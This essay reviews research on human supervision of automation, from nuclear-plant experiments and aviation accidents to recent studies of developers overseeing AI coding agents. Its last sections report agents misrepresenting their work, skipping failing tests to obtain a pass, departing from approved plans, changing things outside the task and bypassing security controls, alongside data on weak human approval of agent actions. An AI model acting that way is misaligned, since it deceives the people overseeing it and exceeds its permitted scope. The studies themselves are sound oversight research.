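In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions. They accepted that the statistical power for response time and task performance may have been weak, and repeated the analysis with data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They put the power of this analysis at 94%, and the differences were again far from significant (*p* = 0.78 for response time and 0.70 for performance). This is better evidence than the original result, but power refers to an effect of a particular size, so the new analysis makes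 a large effect unlikely without ruling out a small one.

Endsley also argued that crews could hardly have been surprised after the first scenario, because every scenario included a stuck valve. The order of the conditions might also have affected the results, since eight crews cannot cover all 24 possible orders of four conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that they had randomised the order, which prevents deliberate bias but can still leave an uneven mix by chance. They also reported that some crews never discovered that they should close the block valve, while others did but were slow to do it again when the disturbance was different. So the task stayed difficult, but this doesn't show that the later faults were unexpected.

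Endsley also suggested that the crews had no competing tasks to distract them from the procedure. This is unlikely, because the scenarios required operators to watch for new problems while still diagnosing earlier ones.

Loft proposed using Bayes factors to interpret results that are not significant. A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses, so it can measure the evidence that there is no effect, which an ordinary significance test does not do. Loft recommended calculating it for new studies and for existing ones with experts, and cited a convention in which a factor above 3 is weak evidence and one above 10 is strong. Jamieson and Skraaning were interested but wary, since a Bayes factor depends on what researchers assume beforehand about the size of the effect.

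Suppose eight crews perform exactly the same, on average, under two degrees of automation. If the correlation is again 0.5, the Bayes factor favouring no effect over the hypothesis that automation slows crews by 0.46 standard deviations is e^(8 × 0.46² ÷ 2), or about 2.3. Even a perfect null result from eight crews would fall short of weak evidence against an effect of that size. With 39 crews, the same result would give a factor of about 62.

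Other studies with experienced participants do little to settle the matter. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) found no consistent pattern in the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students. Endsley replied that one of these had six participants and another had three in each condition. In a third, 20 air traffic controllers tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.14). The meta-analysis's ranking method treats a result like this as a tie, so a group of small studies can seem to show no effect when each is inconclusive.

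### Automating a reactor start-up

In a 2009 experiment at Halden, the automation did far more of the operators' job. It took the simulated plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power while doing basic monitoring. The operators supported it when plant systems failed. They had never worked with automation that actively controlled a whole plant, and the researchers expected them to fall out of the loop.

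Jamieson and Skraaning describe how the researchers looked for such events in several stages. They first searched all the human performance data for unusually low awareness or poor task performance. A plant expert had also watched the crews and pressed one button when a crew seemed to fall out of the loop and another when it recovered. Video, simulator logs and interviews after the scenarios provided further clues.

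Experts reviewed the possible cases and judged that the crew was in the loop in 127 of them and probably out of the loop in 17. They then examined those 17 more closely to decide which were true out-of-the-loop events. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance did not occur.

Starting a reactor is a very large composite task, so this is evidence that professionals can follow a long automated sequence. But the search could easily have missed a general decline, because if automation had made every crew slightly slower, no crew would have stood out. The experiment varied the staffing, the displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, but had no manual start-ups for comparison. Some crews also had displays that showed more of what the automation was doing, which may have helped them follow it.

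Another Halden study shows why such comparisons are difficult to design. For a 1998 experiment, two plant experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios into low and high automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check this sorting by counting how often the plant's automatic devices acted, how long they were active, and how often operators did the work instead. Different formulas gave such different answers that almost any classification was possible. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that in real work, the level of automation may be inseparable from the task.

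Airlines have had a similar problem. According to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration that Jamieson and Skraaning cite, several airlines gave up policies based on fixed levels of automation because pilots can switch on the parts of an autopilot system in many combinations. This is a good argument against giving a whole plant or cockpit a single score. The argument applies less to an experiment that keeps the task the same and changes only how a procedure system carries it out.

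### The trade-off in Idaho

Researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory did find the trade-off in a simulated process plant, though their participants were not professional operators. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments. The plant, an invented chemical works that supplied two customers, was simple enough for beginners but kept some features planned for small nuclear reactors.

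In the first experiment, 101 psychology students each spent about an hour on the task. Situation awareness did not differ between levels of automation, but many students lost control of the plant and never regained it. The second experiment therefore used simpler controls, with 16 laboratory employees, four of whom had worked as process operators. Each spent about ten hours on the experiment over five days and had to run the plant by hand for ten minutes without a safety shutdown before continuing.

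Participants had to keep seven tank levels, temperatures and concentrations within set limits. They did this in four ways:

- In manual control, they operated every valve, pump and heater.
- With intermediate automation, the computer suggested each correction and carried it out if they agreed.
- With adaptable automation, they could hand over any of four groups of tasks, such as running the heater tank, although they could hand over later stages of the process only together with the earlier ones.
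- With automatic control, the computer ran everything unless they took over a valve or pump.

Each 20-minute session included two changes in a customer's order and two faults. In a typical fault, a pump gradually lost flow with no direct warning, and the participant had to adjust it, first taking it out of automatic control if necessary. The researchers froze the simulation three times per session to ask the participant which measurements were out of range and what had happened in the past three minutes.

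| Average result | Manual | Intermediate | Adaptable | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds out of range in the minute after production resumed with a new order | 8.0 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Seconds out of range in the minute after a fault | 5.8 | 7.0 | 11.9 | 16.7 |
| Safety shutdowns after a fault | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Score for recalling recent events, out of 6 | 5.81 | 5.74 | 5.74 | 5.73 |

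Automatic control was best when an order changed and worst after a fault, which is consistent with the lumberjack effect. Adaptable automation came close to automatic control in routine work, but it did not help participants when a pump failed. They still rated it the least complex of the four and said it left them the most spare attention.

The evidence on situation awareness is much weaker. Le Blanc and colleagues concluded that awareness was poorer with more automation, but the scores for recent events differ by less than a tenth of a point, with no significance test. On the question about current conditions, operators scored lowest under manual control, at 6.83 out of 7, compared with about 6.95 for the others. That question was also easier under automation, because the plant was more often running normally, so the right answer was more often that nothing was out of range.

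Despite the trade-off, automatic control led to less time out of range overall. Compared with manual control, it reduced time out of range by 19.0 seconds over the three minutes around each change of order, but added 10.9 seconds in the minute after each fault. By the earlier break-even formula, manual control would be better only if faults made up more than 64% of these events. This calculation treats all time out of range as equally harmful and ignores anything more than a minute after a fault, so it is a poor guide to rare but severe accidents.

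The contrast with Halden is also relevant to the debate over what counts as a failure. Plant equipment broke in both experiments, but in Idaho the automation kept running the faulty pump, while at Halden it could not continue past the stuck valve. The harm from automation may therefore depend less on which part fails than on whether the automation's behaviour reveals the failure. But the experiments differed in many other ways, including the participants' training and how much continuous adjustment the task required.

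The results for intermediate automation fit the same explanation. Participants who approved each correction did nearly as well after a fault as those working by hand, perhaps because each request for approval drew their attention to the plant. They were also still making the decisions, which might have helped.

### Experience, crews and surprise

Licensed operators' years of knowledge about how a plant behaves should help them take over, but the operators in the start-up experiment were new to the automation. Even with experienced participants, an experiment lasting a few days cannot test Bainbridge's warning that skills fade over years of reliable automation.

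Practice with a particular system can matter almost as much as the degree of automation. In Idaho, the average time out of range after a fault fell from 15.1 seconds on the first day of testing to 8.1 on the fourth, even though participants had already trained for a day. That 7.0-second improvement is about two-thirds of the difference between manual and automatic control. An experiment with beginners may therefore overestimate how long trained people take to respond, even if it correctly shows which design is worse.

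A crew can also make up for one person's loss of awareness. If one operator misses an open valve, another may notice it in time for the crew to respond without delay. This is good for safety, but it may hide a problem that would appear if fewer people were on duty. Plants that use automation to reduce staffing would lose some of this protection.

Realistic scenarios also change how much a delay matters. A 12-second delay could be serious for two aircraft on crossing tracks but trivial for a crew with several minutes to close a valve. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that lumberjack effects outside the laboratory are too small to matter. That could be true in a slow process but not in a cockpit.

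Small samples are common in this field because licensed operators are scarce. Converse (1995) also used eight teams, of two operators each, to compare paper procedures with an earlier computerised system. Researchers would need about 39 three-person crews (117 operators) to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.46 standard deviations between two degrees of automation if a crew's results correlate at 0.5, or about 17 crews (51 operators) if they correlate at 0.8.

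Researchers could reduce the cost by using novices for the large experiments and professionals to check the findings. Researchers for the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, did this for common control-room tasks. They ran three large experiments to develop methods for testing novices, then a fourth with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. A similar programme on automated procedures could also test what happens when the procedure system indicates that a valve has closed but it is still open, a case the Halden experiment did not include.

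## Accidents and observation at work

In some accidents, automation misled experienced crews into believing that all was well while it kept running or stopped doing part of its job.

### Mode errors in the cockpit

Many such beliefs concern modes, which are settings that change how a machine responds to the same input. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start a DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a mode error combines a person who has lost track of the setting with a device that responds differently to the same input depending on that setting.

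In an airliner, selecting one mode can change several functions at once. The autopilot controls pitch (how far the nose points up or down), and the autothrottle controls engine thrust. In vertical speed mode, the autopilot uses pitch to hold a chosen rate of descent while the autothrottle uses thrust to hold the speed. In flight level change mode, the autothrottle sets idle thrust for a descent or climb thrust for a climb, and the autopilot uses pitch to hold the speed.

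Pressing one button therefore changes the function of both devices and the effect of the other controls. For example, if the pilot selects a lower speed during a descent, the engines slow down in the first mode, but in the second the nose rises and the aircraft descends less steeply. A pilot thinking about the rate of descent may follow the mode's effect on pitch but lose track of its effect on thrust.

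Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, describe a lack of mode awareness as not knowing or understanding what the automation is doing and will do next. They treat it as a problem of coordination between crew and machine, not simply a problem with pilots. They had earlier surveyed 887 Boeing 737-300 pilots at one airline about times when the flight management system surprised them, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had been puzzled may have been more likely to reply.

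The pilots sent 28 reports of modes that changed without a command from the crew. Most often, the aircraft had been climbing or descending so steeply that its speed left the target range, and the system switched from vertical speed mode to level change mode. The rate of climb or descent could then change dramatically.

Pilots also had trouble with modes that carry out a long sequence of actions. One crew had programmed a whole descent from 31,000 feet, but air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000, and they did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started descending, it stayed level. By the time the pilots worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The aircraft then descended at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

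Six reports concerned the mode that guides an aircraft down its final approach. In one, a controller suddenly asked the crew to stop descending and turn left. The pilots tried the modes for holding altitude and selecting a heading, but neither replaced the approach mode, so they switched off all the automatic flight systems. Because the approach mode lacked the flexibility of a play, the crew, close to the ground and short of time, could only let the approach continue or take over everything.

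### Asiana flight 214

On 6 July 2013 a Boeing 777 from Seoul struck a seawall while landing at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published the findings of its investigation in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). Lacagnina (2014) retells the flight step by step in *Mismanaged Descent*.

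The pilot flying had 9,684 hours of experience but only 33.5 in the 777. An instructor on his first flight in that role sat beside him and monitored, while a third pilot observed from behind. The radio beam that normally guides aircraft down to the runway was out of service, so the crew had to manage the descent without it.

The aircraft was too high well before the mode error. It was descending in flight level change mode when a controller asked the crew to slow to 180 knots. The pilot selected that speed, the autopilot raised the nose to slow down, and the rate of descent fell to 300 feet a minute. The navigation displays showed the aircraft drifting above its path, but the pilot did not react promptly. He later changed to vertical speed mode and chose rates of descent that were mostly too low. The aircraft was 450 feet too high at 5.4 nautical miles from the runway.

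At about this point the pilot set 3,000 feet in the altitude selector, the height to climb to if the crew had to abandon the landing. He then switched back to flight level change mode, expecting it to steepen the descent. But in this mode the aircraft flies towards the selected altitude, which was now above it, so the autothrottle added thrust and the nose rose. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the thrust levers back to idle and pushed the nose down.

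When the pilot moved the levers by hand, the autothrottle switched to a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves them where the pilot puts them. No automatic system was now controlling the speed.

| Point in the approach | What the crew could see or hear | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot pulls the levers to idle | The word HOLD on the mode display | None of the three pilots noticed it |
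| 1,300 feet, 165 knots | Four white lights by the runway, meaning "too high" | The instructor said "speed"; the pilot selected 137 knots and descended faster |
| 500 feet, 137 knots | Speed on target and lights showing slightly high, but levers at idle and a descent of 1,200 feet a minute | They continued |
| 219 feet, about 130 knots | Four red lights, meaning "too low" | The instructor said "it's low"; the pilot raised the nose, which slowed the aircraft further |
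| 90 feet, about 110 knots | Low speed on the display, after a warning at 120 knots | The instructor said "speed" and pushed the levers forward |
| 39 feet, 103 knots | The control column shook to warn of a stall | The instructor called for the crew to abandon the landing, too late |

At 500 feet, where crews normally judge whether an approach is stable, the airspeed was exactly on target. But it had fallen by 28 knots over the previous 800 feet of descent, and the engines were turning at 24% of full speed when they should have been at about 56%. A pilot who read the speed correctly and trusted the autothrottle to maintain it had no reason to expect a further drop. In Endsley's terms, the pilot's perception could have been accurate while the projection was badly wrong. The aircraft reached 219 feet about 16 seconds after passing 500 feet, judging from its speed and the distance it covered.

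The pilot told investigators he had believed the autothrottle was "always working". Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator, explains that HOLD was an exception Boeing had built into a full-time autothrottle. It let pilots adjust the thrust temporarily without disengaging the system. In older models, they had to disengage it to do this. According to Lacagnina, other Asiana pilots and instructors had similar misunderstandings.

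Another hidden connection was between the autothrottle and the flight directors, which show each pilot steering guidance. If the crew had switched both flight directors off at the same time, the autothrottle would have returned to its speed mode and held 137 knots, even though the switches seemed to affect only the pilots' displays. Asiana crews had an informal practice of turning both off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a slide presentation on the accident, notes that the manuals did not mention this practice. On this flight, the two were never off at the same time.

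The cockpit's mode display showed HOLD, so the feedback was available, but the crew had no prompt to look at it. Asiana's procedures required pilots to announce their selections, which could have provided that prompt, but the pilot did not announce flight level change, and the instructor was probably setting the flaps at that moment. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked Asiana to reinforce these announcements, tell crews to turn off both flight directors when not following them, and allow more manual flying.

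Both bundling and automation contributed to the accident. The button changed pitch and thrust together when the pilot wanted only a steeper descent, and he had less reason to check the speed because he thought the automation was controlling it. The NTSB thought that with more practice flying the 777 by hand, he would most likely have noticed the speed falling and added power. This is consistent with Bainbridge's warning about fading skill, but one accident is not enough to test it. Fatigue and the instructor's inexperience also contributed.

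The mode error alone was not enough to cause the crash, because the crew could still have abandoned the landing at 500 feet, as the airline's rules required. Boeing test pilots flew the approach in a simulator, starting from the point where the aircraft had been 450 feet too high, and could not stabilise it by 500 feet without descending faster than Asiana allowed.

### A day without a warning

Having more time does not help a crew notice an error if they have no reason to check for one. Lee and Seppelt describe the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system lost its satellite signal and began estimating the ship's position from its speed and heading. The error in this estimate grew for more than 24 hours while the electronic chart showed the ship on course. The crew also overlooked other boats, lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water.

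The chart combined several sources into one position. This was convenient while all the sources worked, but the display didn't show how reliable the combined position was. Showing the time of the last satellite reading might have revealed the failure without making the crew navigate by hand.

Automation can also remove checks that nobody listed as part of the job. Sailors who plot positions on a paper chart check each other's work and discuss their doubts, and they have less occasion to do so with an electronic chart. Lee and Seppelt report a similar loss in paper mills, where automation moved operators from the factory floor to control rooms, away from the vibrations, sounds and smells they had relied on. A function allocation based only on the official procedure would miss these sources of awareness.

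Training can lag behind such changes. According to Lee and Seppelt, 75% of the questions in a US Coast Guard exam for radar operators tested skills that the new equipment had automated. The exam gave much less coverage to interpreting the movements of more ships and understanding the automation, which operators now needed to do. But owners had a reason to automate, because cargo ships and tankers that once needed 30 to 40 crew could sail with 8 to 12.

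### Air defence crews as supervisors

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes what happened as crews became supervisors of the automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot on and off for more than 35 years.

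Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is more likely to mistake one object for another. Its automatic mode also gave operators few chances to influence a decision before the system fired.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders improvised a hold point by keeping the launchers on standby. The units could stay in automatic mode, but they could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

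Radar interference then produced a false missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the units were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile's own seeker searched for a target and, with no enemy missile there, found the F-18.

This was a mode error with a bundled command. In semi-automatic mode, the order would only have prepared the launchers, leaving the decision to fire for later, but in automatic mode it also fired them. The hold point failed because a routine preparation step also released it, so the system could fire without anyone deciding that it should. A separate command to fire would have given the director time to question the track.

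An Army inquiry recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do. Intervention was also hard to prepare for. The Army general who asked for help afterwards described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

Hawley blames much of the trouble on training and staffing. After the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot had seemed successful against Iraqi missiles, the Army used less experienced crews and gave them less training. It also moved operators to other jobs before they became proficient. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, say that crews learned facts about air defence and which buttons to press, but got little practice in using what they knew to decide what to do. They recommend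 realistic scenarios with detailed feedback, and enough time to develop expertise.

According to Hawley, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the crew cannot judge when to intervene. But he doubts that training can solve the whole problem, and thinks it is often unreasonable to expect people to supervise such a system reliably. The Army later taught crews to question the system's identification of targets, but similar errors occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

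The account comes from one closely involved expert, and it can't be used to separate the effects of training from those of the system's design. But it is more than hindsight, because Hawley had warned the Army in an unpublished paper in 1992. A member of the inquiry later told him that he had predicted everything that happened. Hawley claims only that specialists can predict the kinds of error that will occur, not when or how often.

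The incidents also did not show that the Army could do without automation. After the F-18 was hit, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for units to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat.

### A taxonomy of automation failures

In 2024 Skraaning and Jamieson, whose Halden findings had started the lumberjack dispute, used aviation accidents to build a taxonomy of automation failure. They wanted experiments to include the kinds of failure operators meet at work, not just sudden loss of automation. Their taxonomy classifies mechanisms, the recognisable ways in which equipment, software and people work badly, individually or together. The examples below come from one of the 15 commentaries on their article.

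| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | The automation loses a function | Ice on the instruments deprived Midwest Express 490 of reliable speed readings |
| Systemic automation failure | The automation works as designed but in unsuitable conditions, or it hides another fault | An automatic system on Air Transat 236 masked the failure of a component |
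| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design hides modes or divides authority badly | The autothrottle on Asiana 214 entered an unexpected mode |
| Human and organisational slip or misconception | People switch the automation off by accident, or lack the training to handle it | The crew of Eastern 401 deactivated automation without meaning to |

Shayne Loft objected that the categories overlap. He asked how an elementary failure that produces inaccurate output differs from an interaction breakdown in which the automation misleads the operator. He also asked how hidden logic, which counts as a systemic failure, differs from hidden modes, which count as an interaction breakdown.

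Skraaning and Jamieson replied that two mechanisms can affect the operator in the same way but have different origins. In an elementary failure, the automation has lost a function, while a breakdown results from a weakness in how designers arranged the interaction. Designers usually create hidden modes on purpose, even if doing so is unwise, but they do not intend faults in the automation's logic.

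This reply works for HOLD, which Boeing created deliberately. The commentary also classifies Asiana 214 as a systemic failure, because the automation worked as intended but outside the conditions it was designed for. The two classifications are consistent if the categories sort mechanisms instead of whole accidents. The NTSB's description of the cause, an unintended deactivation of speed control, would also fit the fourth category. All three labels could describe the same few seconds, so two researchers counting failures by category might reach different totals.

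The distinction also depends on knowing what the designers intended, which operators rarely do. A pilot who is losing speed needs to know that nothing is controlling the speed, whether or not the designers planned it that way. Endsley also objected that there was no evidence that the categories affect human performance differently. Skraaning and Jamieson accepted this and said that experiments on systemic failures were under way at Halden.

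Even with blurred boundaries, the taxonomy can reveal gaps in research. Two other commentators, Kanaan and Donmez, used it to classify 93 failures from experiments on automated driving. Of these, 82 involved unexpected or hidden modes, and only two studies used systemic failures. Such experiments leave out situations like the one on Aeroflot Nord 821, where the automation compensated for an unusual control condition, masking the problem until it disengaged and the crew had to take over.

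### Mechanisms without rates

An accident investigation can show that a mechanism is possible and how it unfolded in detail. It can also find causes that an experimenter would not think to include, such as flight director switches that change what the autothrottle does. But it starts from a bad outcome, and *Perspectives on Human Error* warns that the search for causes tends to stop at the people closest to the failure. Investigators who know that the speed was falling can also easily pick out the engine reading that mattered from everything else the crew had to watch.

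Accidents are also poor evidence of how often a mechanism occurs, because crews who notice a problem in time seldom leave a detailed record. The Asiana crew's decision to continue an unstable approach was a common one. Lacagnina reports that crews continue about 97% of such approaches to landing. According to KQED, US and European regulators had warned Boeing about the problem with HOLD before the crash, but nobody knows how many other crews had misunderstood the mode and recovered.

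Suppose two airliner designs each have one accident per million flights because of mode errors. Crews flying the first lose track of a mode on 1,000 of those flights and recover on 999, while crews flying the second lose track on ten and recover on nine. The accident reports might look the same, but the first design mainly needs clearer modes, while the second needs to give crews a better chance of recovering.

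Even when someone has counted the successes, there may be too few cases for a useful rate. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements in 2003. That is 18%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%, even if every engagement carried the same risk.

A better estimate would need records of ordinary operations that include the errors people caught. Sarter and Woods's survey included surprises that didn't lead to an accident, but it counted pilots' reports, not the flights on which a surprise could have happened.

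## Studies of people supervising AI agents

AI agents use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to choose and take actions that carry out a person's request. The software can log when a user approves or interrupts an action, so companies that sell agents can supply some of the records of ordinary work that accident reports lack. Most of the research is on coding agents, which write and run software.

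### From one request to many steps

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent works in a loop. The agent plans how to make progress, acts, observes the outcome and plans again. The model does the planning, while the surrounding software turns its output into tool calls, such as reading a file or running a command, and returns the results. The software can also pause for a person's approval.

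Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to add a feature that lets an online shop's customers change their delivery address after ordering. The agent searches the code, proposes a plan to change three files, edits them and runs the shop's automated tests. One test fails because the warehouse keeps its own copy of each address. The agent edits a fourth file, runs the tests again and reports that the feature works.

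The automated procedures in the Halden experiment also carried out many steps, but their designers had written those steps beforehand and operators could learn them. Nobody listed the fourth file in advance, and the agent might take different steps the next time it receives the same request. A departure from a fixed procedure is a warning sign, but an agent's unexpected step may be either an error or a sensible response to something it found, and the developer has to work out which.

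The developer can follow the work in four main ways:

| What the developer sees | What it can show | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| A plan before work starts | The intended approach | Later changes to the approach |
| Approval prompts | One command or edit at a time | How each action fits into the whole task |
| A log | The tool calls and their results, in order | Which of them mattered |
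| A final report | The outcome in a few sentences | Errors that the agent missed or misreported |

The same arrangement is possible outside software. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) describes a prototype that divides an operator's spoken or written command into subtasks, such as finding a location and selecting drones. The operator previews and approves the actions before any drone moves, and receives a summary afterwards. The set of subtasks resembles a play that the software composes in response to the command.

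Agents can now carry out much longer sequences of steps than they could a year ago. As of late 2026, they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reid and colleagues say that agents do best in software, because programs can check the results quickly, and struggle most in fields such as law, where checking takes a qualified person. Agents can also invent answers, lose track of long tasks and misstate how confident they are.

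### Approving actions one at a time

An approval prompt pauses an AI agent before a single action until a person approves it. Anthropic originally set its coding agent, Claude Code, to ask before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off. The approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfectly attentive user who rejects only the dangerous prompts will approve 99.9%.

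In an experiment that gives better evidence, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers to work with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so these rates compare testers who saw it early with others who saw it late.

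An automated check that uses a model to judge each action blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval to the automated check would have raised the share caught only from 89% to 89.6%.

Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with a real customer database. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The command was also clearly dangerous, while many real mistakes are harder to recognise.

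People seem to examine a whole plan more closely than each request in a long series of small ones. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. However, plans may also need changing more often than commands do, so rejection rates do not measure attention directly.

Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from about 5% to 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent). Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the work and step in when necessary. That is plausible, but users who have switched off the prompts can no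 longer stop an action by refusing it, so some interruptions may replace refusals.

Developers who carefully review an AI agent's finished code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant.

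This gap matters because some actions leave no trace in the code. In the online shop, an agent could send customers' addresses to an outside service while testing the feature and still produce a correct program. Someone who read only the program would not find out.

Developers who knew about the risks did not report reviewing agents' actions more closely either. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. Wu and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for how long and how often people had used agents. However, the volunteers reported their own behavior, and those who often approved actions without close review may have learned about the problems by experiencing them.

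In the survey, 83% of the developers said agents reduced their workload, but 63% found at least five of ten supervision activities very or extremely mentally demanding. Half reported both. As in Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, people can be busy and still lose awareness of the automated task.

### How developers say they supervise agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described setting limits for the agent beforehand, planning with it, watching it work and reviewing the result.

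The developers rarely watched their agents work. Most looked through an agent's reasoning only when they had a reason to, and some noticed trouble only because a task was taking unusually long. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that watching seemed unnecessary because the developers gave the agents small tasks. They divided large jobs into pieces they could test separately, limiting the size of each bundle to make review easier.

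When something went wrong, correcting the agent partway through was difficult. One developer found that redirecting the agent did not get it back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Developers also had to review the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts of it.

To save time, several developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent had done. One said, "I don't care what it does in between." In the online shop example, this developer would know about the three files in the plan but might never learn that the agent had changed a fourth. That change might be correct, but the developer would not know to check whether the warehouse still received the right address.

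Others treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests and the tests captured everything the designer wanted. It is hard to write tests that thorough. The shop's tests could all pass, for example, even if customers could still change the address of a parcel that had already left the warehouse. If the agent also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the code and the tests.

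The developers also skimmed summaries and trusted agents more in unfamiliar areas. One had released a feature in a programming language they had learned less than a month before, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Reading each step is a weak safeguard if the reader can't judge whether it is right.

These accounts rely on what people remember doing. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) combines 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers. It describes more thorough supervision, in which developers plan first and validate everything the agent produces. Experience may explain some of the difference between developers. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) examined 6,819 accepted sets of changes that agents proposed to software projects. Occasional contributors tended to accept changes even when verification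 was incomplete, while core developers reviewed them in more depth.

### Failures that users report

An agent's plan is a risky guide to its work if the agent departs from it, and many users complain that agents do. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities. They looked for delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way the user did not expect or want, and excluded complaints that an agent was merely unable to solve a problem.

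The researchers built a classifier from a language model and used it to find 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. They sorted the failures into 23 categories in seven groups.

| Group | Example | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and use of resources | The agent keeps running without making progress | 29.0% |
| Following instructions and plans | The agent departs from an approved plan | 26.8% |
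| Misrepresentation | The agent reports an action it never took | 17.3% |
| Limits of authority | The agent changes something outside the task | 15.7% |
| Social norms | The agent expresses unjustified confidence | 6.8% |
| Exposure of information | The agent reveals private data | 2.5% |
| Deceptive optimisation | The agent skips failing tests to obtain a pass | 1.9% |

The largest category was continuing without making progress (15.4%), followed by violating explicit instructions (13.0%), departing from the expected course or plan (11.5%) and misrepresenting what the agent had done (10.3%). False reports are a particular problem for situation awareness because they give the developer a reason to stop checking the agent's work.

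These percentages don't measure how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many tasks the Reddit users delegated and people post mainly about memorable problems. Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 experienced users, who read scenarios for five categories of failure and said which kinds they had experienced. The share of respondents who had experienced a category was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (rank correlation 0.03).

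Fifteen of 17 people had seen an agent give in to the user despite contrary evidence, although such cases made up only 1.4% of the Reddit failures. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, and one of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. The last two figures may be too low, because people can report only what they noticed.

Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Categories rated more serious were generally rated harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These ratings are opinions about scenarios rather than tests of detection, and a failure may seem more serious because it is hard to see.

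Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% of complaints to 21%, while problems with stopping and resources grew as a share. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents follow instructions better and that users have responded by giving them larger tasks. However, the share of problems with stopping and resources could have grown only because there were fewer complaints about instructions and plans.

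### Detecting errors and understanding the result

Experiments can test whether people notice failures, because the researchers know when a failure has occurred. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that still passed the automatic checks, or code that visibly failed those checks.

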